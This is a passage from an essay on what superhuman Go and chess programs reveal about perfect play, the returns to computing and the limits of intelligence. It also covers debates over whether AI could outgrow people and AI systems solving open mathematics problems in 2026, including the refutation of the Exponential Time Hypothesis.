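Long before AlphaGo, professionals liked to guess what handicap they would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a discussion that Myers (2005) began, quotes a book as saying that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional supposedly would have wanted four stones if he were betting his life on the game.

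Myers tried to replace the guess with a calculation. Suppose professionals who analyse a lost game can find a clear win for the loser half of the time. A player who never missed those wins would score 75 per cent against an otherwise equal opponent, instead of 50. If a one-stone advantage produces a score of 67 per cent, 75 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about a stone and a half. Myers then assumed that a perfect player would be three times as far ahead, which gives 4.5 stones.

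The first assumption is weak. Another player in the discussion, who had watched many televised analyses, objected that if the loser could have improved, so could the winner at an earlier move, and so on back to the start of the game. Finding an improvement for one side therefore doesn't show that it would have won. Nothing supports the factor of three either. The calculation mainly shows how little anyone could know about perfect play before a stronger player existed.

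AlphaGo changed professionals' idea of what a stronger player looked like. The American Go Association's *Ke Jie* (2017) quotes Ke Jie, after his loss to AlphaGo in May 2017, as saying that it had been "quite humanlike" the year before but had become "like a god of Go". Yet the best professionals did not immediately conclude that the old guess of three or four stones was too low. By 2019 Shin Jin-seo reportedly thought top professionals would never need four stones against a program. Players debated that claim in *3 stones handicap against AI*, a discussion Sorin started (2019).

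One participant pointed out that Shin's claim does not necessarily underestimate the programs. If the best humans are only three stones below perfect play, no program can give them four, however fast computers become. Others thought three was too low, because programs could already give about two stones and were still improving. Shin says in NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* (2026) that KataGo has become far stronger since 2020.

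The official said that professionals sometimes lose to KataGo with a four-stone handicap, which suggests that the old guess was too low for many of them. For Shin, the match shows only that the gap is at least about two stones. No one knows how far KataGo is from perfect play, but the gap isn't zero, because stronger versions keep appearing.

Perfect play also doesn't determine how White should play a handicap game. If White gives two stones and both sides play perfectly, White loses. A perfect player who cares only about winning therefore has no reason to prefer one move to another, because every move loses against perfect replies. We could require it to lose by as few points as possible, but it would still play as if its opponent were perfect. A player who knew which problems people get wrong would do better against them. One participant in the 2019 discussion suggested that professionals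 might need four stones against God, the perfect player, but six against the Devil, who also exploits human weaknesses. Another doubted that trickery could be worth two stones against professionals. The results of specialised chess programs make it more plausible that trickery could be worth that much, but nobody has run the same experiment in Go.

The participants also disagreed about how much of the gap people could close. One predicted that professionals would gain two or three stones in 50 years. This player thought the programs were ahead mainly in judging positions, and that people could learn most of the differences in style, apart from play in the centre. Another replied that reading decides nearly all top-level games and that people can't read much further than they already do. This is the same disagreement as the one between the blind-spot and calculation readings. So far the second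 player's prediction looks better for the average professional, whose gain of one or two points in the opening is worth at most about a seventh of a stone, though Shin may have gained much more.

### What more computing buys

Programs get stronger with more computing power, whether they use it to search further before a move or to train for longer. We can estimate how much strength each doubling of search adds from the ratings given earlier for networks with and without search. AlphaGo Zero could make about 20,000 visits in five seconds if it ran at the same speed as in training, which is about 14 doublings from a single evaluation.

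| Program | Visits | Elo gained over policy alone | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | About 20,000 | 2,130 | 149 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 | 693 | 80 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 400 | 566 | 65 |

These figures are averages over the whole range, so doubling from one visit to two may add much more or less strength than doubling from 10,000 to 20,000. Chess programs generally gain less from each doubling at higher levels, because more of their games end in draws.

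In 2021, Andy Jones studied the effect of training as well as search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game without draws in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Over most of the range of computation he tested, a program that used about twice as much as its opponent won roughly two thirds of their games. On boards of up to 9 by 9, ratings rose steadily with computation, then levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. Programs needed more computation on larger boards to get equally close to perfect play, and Jones could predict how much more from the results on smaller boards.

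Jones also found that training could replace search. Each tenfold increase in training let a program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. If T is the computing spent on training and S the amount spent on each move, strength stays about the same when

S × T^1.18 = constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. This stops working when the search has shrunk to a single evaluation. Since developers pay for training once and for search at every move, a program that will play many games is cheaper to run if it trains for longer. The result also supports the idea that a network's instinct and its search are partly interchangeable.

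Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design better machines at an ever-increasing pace. In a 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, he showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of the programs' methods had both grown exponentially.

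Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Let I be a machine's intelligence at time t. If progress in design depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, then

dI/dt = c × log I

and after a long time T, intelligence will have grown roughly in proportion to T log T. That is barely faster than a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design works this way, though he found it very plausible. His point was that those who predict an explosion have to explain why it doesn't.

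The argument depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of output, and Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Every 120 points roughly doubles the odds of winning, meaning the expected score divided by the opponent's. If each doubling of computing is worth g Elo points, the odds against a fixed opponent grow with computing C as

odds ∝ C^(g/120)

For the two chess programs in the table, the exponent is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the odds of beating a rival grow more slowly than computing. For AlphaGo Zero the exponent is about 1.2, so the odds grow faster than computing. In Jones's Hex experiments it is about 1, so doubling the computing roughly doubles the odds. A straight line on Felten's graph can therefore reflect diminishing, constant or increasing returns, if returns are measured by these odds.

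The gains can also be measured in points on the board. If each point is worth 112 Elo, the rate on tuesdaybornwhale's computer, a doubling of computing that adds 149 Elo would improve a program by only about 1.3 points. Improving by 18 points, the gap between Shin and KataGo at the start of their games, would take about 14 more doublings, or 16,000 times as much computing. This assumes that the rate stays the same, and a program near perfect play may not have 18 points left to gain.

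## What the results imply about limits on intelligence

Nobody can do better than perfect play, so ability at Go has a definite limit, even if we don't know how far away it is. Several writers have used game programs to argue about how far machines could surpass people in other fields, few of which have a limit we can define so exactly. Before AlphaGo, the psychologist Gobet (1997) used chess to argue that progress in AI had confirmed strict limits on human information processing, which intuition only partly remedies. Gobet also hoped that machines would help people get round these limits by extending their knowledge and processing capacity.

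### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), treats the program as evidence in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether a single AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, or "foom". As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought that accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies mattered more than a system's basic design. Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

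1. People built up their knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children from an early age.
2. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and became superhuman in three days.
3. If accumulated knowledge were a strong barrier to rapid progress, a program without it should have done worse.
4. Accumulated human skill is therefore a weak barrier, and a better design can overcome it quickly.

Yudkowsky put the conclusion more bluntly: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He also stressed that within about two years, programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than all of them, without any program improving its own design. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

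The experiments support Yudkowsky's view that design matters, but not his low opinion of human skill. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, AlphaGo Zero's design added about 1,200 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several human joseki and chose the same move as professionals about half the time, which suggests that their knowledge had value.

Hanson replied that the debate had been about one system outgrowing the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that far surpass people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. In Hanson's experience, most practical problems require combining such tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing that complexity. He thought the best evidence would come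 from systems that are good at many things, and in 2017 the human brain was arguably the only example.

Hanson was right that one game could not settle the question, but broader systems have appeared since. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, describes how large language models have caught up with people on many measurable tasks, including the bar exam. These models mostly share one basic design, which favours Yudkowsky's side. But they learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they are poor evidence that accumulated knowledge doesn't matter.

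Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that people still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. But this compares calendar time, not experience. AlphaGo Zero may have played no more games than people had over those centuries, and gained its experience faster because DeepMind ran so many games at once.

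Suppose a developer in another field needs 4.9 million trials, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in training, and can run 1,000 at a time. The work will take about seven months if each trial takes an hour, and 4,900 years if each takes a year. Human knowledge did little to limit Go programs because a machine could replace it quickly by playing millions of games. Where trials are slow, a machine must either learn more from each one or start from what people already know.

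### Are most tasks unlike chess?

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 presentation based on work with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, lists three kinds of limit on human ability, each with an example. Computational limits hold people back in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. The presentation doesn't define these terms, but the examples suggest what they mean. Chess players can't calculate enough, writing may have only so much room for improvement, and medical researchers lack facts that they can get only from experiments. The argument is then:

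1. Machines far surpass people at tasks where a lack of computation is the main thing holding people back.
2. In most real tasks, the main obstacle is something else, such as chance or missing facts.
3. More computation does little to remove those obstacles.
4. Machines will therefore seldom surpass people by as much as they do in chess.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they think that trained teams with simple tools are already close to the "irreducible error" in forecasting political events, the error that nobody could avoid with the available information. They therefore expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than such teams. Better polls can reduce this error. Narayanan and Kapoor also count tools as part of human ability, so an advance in AI may improve people's forecasts as well as AI's.

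As in chess, calculation probably accounts for most of the lead that Go programs have over humans. But the programs also changed how professionals judge strategy. Professionals could leave out the last exchanges of the 3-3 invasion without calculating any better than before. A gap in their knowledge had held them back there, so a single task can involve more than one kind of limit.

Machines can also use search during training to improve the judgements they later make without it. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, because it had learned from the results of earlier searches. A machine that could calculate or practise beforehand may therefore have an advantage in a task that leaves no time for calculation. Even if nobody can search far ahead when making a decision, people may not be near the limit of how well it can be made.

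Go used to be the standard example of a game that was not like chess, until neural networks learned to judge positions. Newman thinks the same is happening to other tasks as language models make up for weaker judgement with speed and a vast memory. He also points out that computers outperform people by far more at arithmetic than at chess. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The lead over grandmasters is smaller because human brains are fairly good at recognising the patterns that matter in chess.

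*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, gives the best direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to think people have already reached that minimum. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting skill, an observer in 2010 would have chosen the best individual forecasters, and a later one would have chosen teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this history, because they expect human performance to improve with training and tools. The remaining disagreement is whether a machine can do much better than people with those tools.

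A plateau in human performance doesn't always mean that people have reached their limit. Professional Go players became clearly better within a few years of 2015, after decades with hardly any improvement. Before then, it would have been reasonable to think their openings were as close to perfect as people could get. But the checkers champion Marion Tinsley really was close to the limit, so we have to measure the room for improvement in each task.

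In forecasting, machines should be compared with trained teams that use simple tools. If the machines do no better than the teams for several years while improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much more plausible. If the machines clearly outperform the teams, the human level was not the limit.

Newman instead observes that the tasks machines still can't do are increasingly the ones that are hard to measure, and that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. This distinction fits Go better than the contrast between chess and other tasks does. Programmers struggled with Go for decades even though it always had a clear winner. Once they found a good method of learning, that clear result let programs improve without a teacher.

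Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. This argument doesn't depend on any limit on ability, because a program could discover an excellent medical treatment in an hour and hospitals could still take years to adopt it. They also don't think AI systems could reach superintelligence by improving their own design, because a better design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems.

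### Better play and a missing queen

A machine can be far better than people and still do mostly what they do. Sanders uses chess to argue this in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) The argument has these steps:

1. AlphaZero is so strong that it would crush all the world's grandmasters working together.
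2. Yet it rediscovered common human openings, and experts can explain most of its moves.
3. It would still lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen.
4. A superintelligent machine would have to obey the same physical laws as people, much as AlphaZero obeys the same rules.
5. Such a machine would therefore mostly do what people already do, only better, and could not overcome every disadvantage.

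For example, Sanders doesn't expect a superintelligent machine to design a working fusion power plant by thought alone. It would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to learn what it still needed to know, though its simulations and experiments might be better than ours.

In the queen example, Sanders roughly estimates AlphaZero's rating at 3,500 Elo and a pawn's value at 200, which would leave the program at about 1,500 without its queen, far below a grandmaster at 2,500. By the same method, a program without a knight should still beat a grandmaster easily, but Komodo lost 5–1 with that handicap. The figures are unreliable, but Sanders is right that a large enough handicap can outweigh greater skill. KataGo lost two of its three games against Shin Jin-seo when it gave him a two-stone handicap.

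Readers of the post replied that Go looks different. One suggested comparing games by how rich their strategies are. In noughts and crosses, greater intelligence gives no advantage over a careful person. It gives a large advantage in chess, and in Go the programs also overturned more of what experts believed than in chess. The real world allows far more strategies than Go, so on this view the advantage there could be even larger.

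It is plausible that a superior player gains more in games with a wider choice of strategies, but the evidence for this trend is weak. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go theory, as AlphaZero did in chess, so the two games differ only in degree. Chess professionals had also used computers to correct their theory before AlphaZero arrived. The trend also fails in checkers, where people came closer to perfect play than they did in some much smaller chess endgames. A superior player's advantage seems to depend on how many moves are good enough and how well people have been able to study them.

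Sanders's conclusion is also consistent with a machine winning decisively. In a contest that starts level, the machine needs only a large enough advantage to win reliably, as KataGo has against every professional. It doesn't have to be good at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that Stockfish beats every human at chess but misjudges some positions that beginners understand. Such weaknesses matter when an opponent can steer the game into them, as Kellin Pelrine did with the ring attack. In a real conflict, the outcome would depend on the resources each side started with and whether people knew of a weakness they could exploit.

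### Planning over years

A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves, while companies and governments may plan for decades. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior intelligence brings less advantage over such periods. Small uncertainties grow until even a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Long-term strategy depends on events beyond that point, so a machine's greater ability to process information would help little. They conclude that people assisted by AI systems with only short-term goals could compete with an AI system that made its own long-term plans.

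A simple model of a chaotic system, such as the weather, shows why the returns diminish. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e that doubles every d days, and becomes useless when the error reaches L. The forecast is then useful for

T = d × log₂(L / e)

days. If the error doubles every two days, measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. An intelligent forecaster can't avoid this by thinking harder, because the missing information was never in the measurements.

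But a player can gain a long-term advantage without predicting the distant future. Neither Shin nor KataGo could foresee the position 100 moves ahead. Shin lost 14 points of his lead in the second game of their match, or about a tenth of a point for each of his moves. A company that made slightly better decisions than its rivals every day, and corrected its plans as circumstances changed, could similarly pull ahead over several years.

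Barak and Edelman could reply that these are short-term decisions, which a human chief executive could leave to AI systems. Their argument then depends on whether the executive's own choices would do the company much harm. Evidence from chess does little to support them. They mention that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

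Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. However, the executives' scores rose with the size of their companies, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest. Companies may also choose leaders for other qualities, and we can't infer from the scores how useful abilities beyond the human range would be.

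Two readers raised further objections. One wrote that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out a large machine advantage in every kind of long-term strategy, because one would be enough. The other objected to their treating science as short-term work. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, long before anyone could know it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

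Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit on prediction also doesn't show that people are close to it. His main example is a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the project's best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 in the first year, while the other participants scored 0.37. The superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they were better at predicting events 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days.

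However, accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. The results therefore support both sides, because most people predicted events months away much less accurately than was possible, but nobody has shown that much skill is possible over several years.

Sotala also draws on psychologists' work to explain when experts become reliable. They need a field with stable patterns they can learn, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers do not.

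Where experts perform badly because feedback is poor, a machine might find patterns they missed by combining more results than any person sees. It won't do better if there are no patterns to find. Go players got good feedback on some mistakes and poor feedback on others. They soon lost stones if they misread a fight, but only a program played enough games to detect the harm done by a needless exchange in the corner.

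### The conditions that favoured the Go programs

Go gave the programs several advantages that other fields may lack. The arguments depend on them to different degrees:

| Condition | What it allowed | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Programs could calculate the position after any sequence of moves | The expectation of a large lead from calculation |
| Free simulation | Programs could play millions of games in days | Yudkowsky's argument from speed and discarded knowledge |
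| A clear result | Programs could learn without a human judge | The hope that machines will find what experts have missed |
| No hidden information | Programs could search from the true position | The step from Go to richer domains, where much is hidden |

Sanders's argument about physical laws doesn't depend on any of these conditions. Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger when the first two are missing, because a planner must then rely on an imperfect model and can't test many plans. They observe that AlphaZero could choose from a small set of legal moves, see the consequences and go back to try another, which nobody can do with a company or a country.

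They also explain why learning from a distant result is difficult. If each step has a chance q of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to a useful result is

(1 − q)^H

If each step of a task has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of getting every step right is 22 per cent for 150 steps but only 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A program learning a long task by trial and error may therefore rarely succeed, leaving it few successes to learn from. Go largely avoids this problem because every game has a winner. Even when AlphaGo Zero was playing random moves, each game gave it one win and one loss to learn from. A program that mixed chemicals at random might never produce a useful drug, and would then have no success to learn from, even if it could clearly recognise one.

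A lack of fast, safe practice may only slow a machine down. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed only hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because developers could not safely expand the road trials faster. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the task doesn't require decades of practice. Machines might match that pace by learning more from each trial.

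A machine may be able to learn more than a person from the same experience, but Go provides no evidence of this because AlphaGo Zero played far more games than any person could. Its success shows what a machine can do with abundant experience. Language models partly reduce the need for new experience by starting from human records, but the results of experiments that nobody has done are mostly missing from those records.

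A field may meet only some of the conditions. Mathematics has exact rules and proofs that a computer can check, but no opponent whose mistakes make early success easy. Economists have plenty of past data but can rarely repeat an event with one decision changed.

### Why neither reading sets a general limit

Suppose we could measure performance at a task on a single scale. Let H be the best human level, M the best machine's level, and C the best that anyone could achieve with the available information. The two readings of the new Go moves divide the machine's lead into two parts:

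M − H = a + b

The programs' lead over people has two parts, what people could gain by correcting their blind spots and what depends on calculation beyond their ability. Shin still needs a head start of about 18 points against the programs. If he gained one or two points from the new openings, as the average professional did, the original lead over him was about 20 points, and people have closed 5 to 10 per cent of it so far. The first part may be larger than that, since people may still have more to learn.

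The room left for machines to improve is C − M, which doesn't appear in the equation. Whether the programs' lead came entirely from human blind spots or entirely from calculation, they might be close to perfect play or still far from it. We also can't use the value of C in Go for other fields, because C depends only on the rules in Go, but on the atmosphere and the instruments in weather forecasting, and on the limits of the human body in medicine.

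Go professionals had strong incentives and good feedback, yet they overlooked improvements that they could use as soon as they saw them. This suggests that in other fields, too, agreement among experts or a long period without progress is weak evidence that nothing better is within reach. Fields with poorer feedback may have larger blind spots, but the Go results don't show how large, and poor feedback makes learning harder for machines too.

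The calculation reading suggests that machines will lead by a wide margin where they can compute consequences exactly, and that unaided people won't catch up. It gives no reason to think people are near the limit everywhere else. A doctor can't calculate how an illness will develop, but a machine trained on data from millions of patients might detect signs that doctors miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence can't be measured along one dimension, and prefer to ask how much power people and machines have to change their surroundings. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single definition either, yet everyone knows a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Go supports both points. KataGo is plainly stronger than Shin, but its lead looks very different in Elo points than in handicap stones. Felten's argument against an intelligence explosion also depends on which scale we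 use. To say how far a machine could surpass doctors, we would have to choose a measure, such as the number of patients who recover, and then find out how many more could have recovered with the best possible treatment.

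## Mathematics as a test outside games

Go professionals could not tell how much they were missing until a stronger player appeared. Mathematicians were in a similar position until 2026, when AI systems began solving large numbers of problems that had been open for decades.

Outside games, mathematics is the closest test to Go because a computer can check a finished proof exactly. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this check doesn't show that the formal statement captures everything the accompanying paper claims, so people still have to compare the two.

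A proof can't succeed by confusing an opponent, the way some of KataGo's moves may have against Shin Jin-seo. Mathematics also has no short list of legal moves, because a mathematician can define a new object or borrow a tool from a distant field.

In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI start-up, calls the recent results an "AlphaGo Zero moment" because the machines used tools that he thinks would never have occurred to a human. The first AlphaGo is a closer match, because it learned from human examples, as did the language models that now prove theorems. Their proofs can show what mathematicians missed even with the human tradition to draw on, but not what a machine would discover without it.

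### The problems solved in 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Globes reports that AI agents have since proved the full hypothesis.

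Many of the solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published more than 700 papers that solved 372 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9 per cent. It did not say which ones they failed to solve, so we can't tell what kinds of problem are still out of reach.

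*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI mostly gave the model a single prompt per problem. The model searched widely in the sense that it tried 4,000 problems in a few weeks, which no mathematician could seriously do. Some of the 372 may have been fairly easy problems that few people had worked on. This is less likely for the ones at the top of djbinder's list, although many papers can mention a conjecture without trying to settle it.

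### More cases, or a different direction

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is surprising if the machines succeeded mainly by trying more cases, because that method should work best for finding counterexamples. A computer can test numbers much faster than a person, and one number is enough to disprove a claim about all whole numbers, whereas a proof has to cover every number.

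The difference between the two shares means little, because even with 100 AI results the standard error would be four percentage points. But if the machines succeeded because they tried more cases, counterexamples should have made up a much larger share of their results than of human results.

However, a machine can also try many lines of argument, which djbinder's count doesn't measure. A model might abandon 50 approaches before it finds a proof. A counterexample may also need much theory. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026.

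The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, is quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He explains that most people who worked on the conjecture tried to prove it because, like Erdős, they believed it was true. He says the model looked for evidence that it was false, using and extending existing techniques with "superhuman levels of patience". A week later, human researchers adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

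This looks much like the early 3-3 invasion in Go. A shared belief kept experts from looking in the right place, and they could use the idea as soon as they saw it. Patience also mattered, so a blind spot doesn't explain the whole discovery.

Some of the other results look more like ordinary progress. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a theorem about games whose players share quantum entanglement. The theorem concerns how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. OpenAI later proved the full theorem. In his post *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where his 2016 paper left off and then gets past the limits of that paper's strategy. He had always meant to return to the problem, and nothing here suggests that experts had wrongly dismissed an idea.

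### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause contains at most three variables, and each variable can be true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so checking all of them soon becomes impossible as n grows.

Researchers found better methods over several decades. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one from 1985, and Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists the best known by 2019. The last column ignores some smaller factors:

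| Method | Growth in steps | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Try every choice | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618^n | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| Best without randomness, 2019 | 1.328^n | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Best with randomness, 2019 | 1.307^n | 4.2 × 10^11 |

Each method lowered the number that is raised to the power n. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, this number can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, the hypothesis is that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

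OpenAI's algorithm breaks every such limit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

Even with the constant multiplier that the O allows, the fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually falls below any positive c, so the hypothesis is false. But the fraction falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.5 when n is 2^256, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

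The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every choice when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general type would beat the older methods on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Running programs on real formulas could never have revealed that the hypothesis was false. Go professionals had a milder version of this problem, since they could not detect a half-point error from the results of their games.

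Models from Anthropic and OpenAI independently found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof the same day, and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

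### Whether the hypothesis was a blind spot

The three tests for a new Go move are whether people had already tried it, whether experts can use it once they see it, and whether it still works when humans play on. The first test gives a mixed result here. People had worked on faster algorithms for decades, so they had not neglected the problem, and not everyone believed the hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher at MIT, had publicly doubted it and felt "vindicated", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, while Paturi was surprised.

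Experts were certainly able to use the idea. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell had posted another by 28 October. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, which is described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions. The speed at which new proofs appear is therefore weaker evidence of unaided human understanding than it would have been a few years ago.

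A quick simplification is also weak evidence of how hard the original discovery was, because experts simplify human breakthroughs too. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. Suppose experts would quickly simplify nine in ten proofs that exposed a blind spot and six in ten of the rest. If we initially put the probability of a blind spot at 50 per cent, a quick simplification would raise it only to 60 per cent.

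The last test doesn't carry over to mathematics, because a correct proof works equally well for people and machines. The risk of mishandling what came next can't have been a good reason for experts to avoid it. For the calculation reading to hold here, finding the proof must have taken more searching than people could do.

Anthropic's figure of 14 million tokens makes that doubtful. That is roughly 10 million words, which a person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need about 1,100 hours to say, or seven months of full-time work. The estimate leaves out the model's training and any unsuccessful runs, and people don't think only in words. Still, researchers have spent far longer than seven months on 3-SAT. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, made about a trillion evaluations during training.

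Another possible explanation is that experts on satisfiability know only some of the literature involved. Kintali's version combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Sparsification, which replaces a formula with a limited number of formulas that have few clauses, comes from the early work on the hypothesis. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including some on tensor networks and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. On the 7 by 7 Go board, too, the relevant knowledge had been public for years before anyone combined it.

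The models' advantage may therefore have come from drawing on more fields than any one specialist knows. Go programs never needed such breadth. To tell whether the advantage came from breadth, patience or freedom from habit, we would need a full record of what the models tried. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thought process behind the proof.

Belief in the hypothesis led researchers to reject at least one correct conjecture. The Cluster Editing problem asks whether a network can be turned into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k links. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time that grows less than exponentially with k. Others soon showed that this was impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that Cao and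 Chen were right. The fast algorithm doesn't follow automatically from the one for 3-SAT, so somebody had to look for it again.

Yet the experts were not far wrong about how hard 3-SAT is. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker hypothesis can support the same kind of argument. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0, and the new algorithms don't come close to contradicting it. Fortnow adds that these algorithms give nothing new for famous problems such as the travelling salesman. As with the Go openings, experts had missed a real improvement, but one that lets people do little more than they could before.

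### Whether training finds anything new

The models' success doesn't show how they acquired their abilities. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This resembles self-play and raises the same question of whether training widens or narrows the search.

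Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an easier problem in 20 per cent of attempts and a harder one in 1 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 80 per cent but reduces the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40 per cent and the base model 10.5. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the easier one.

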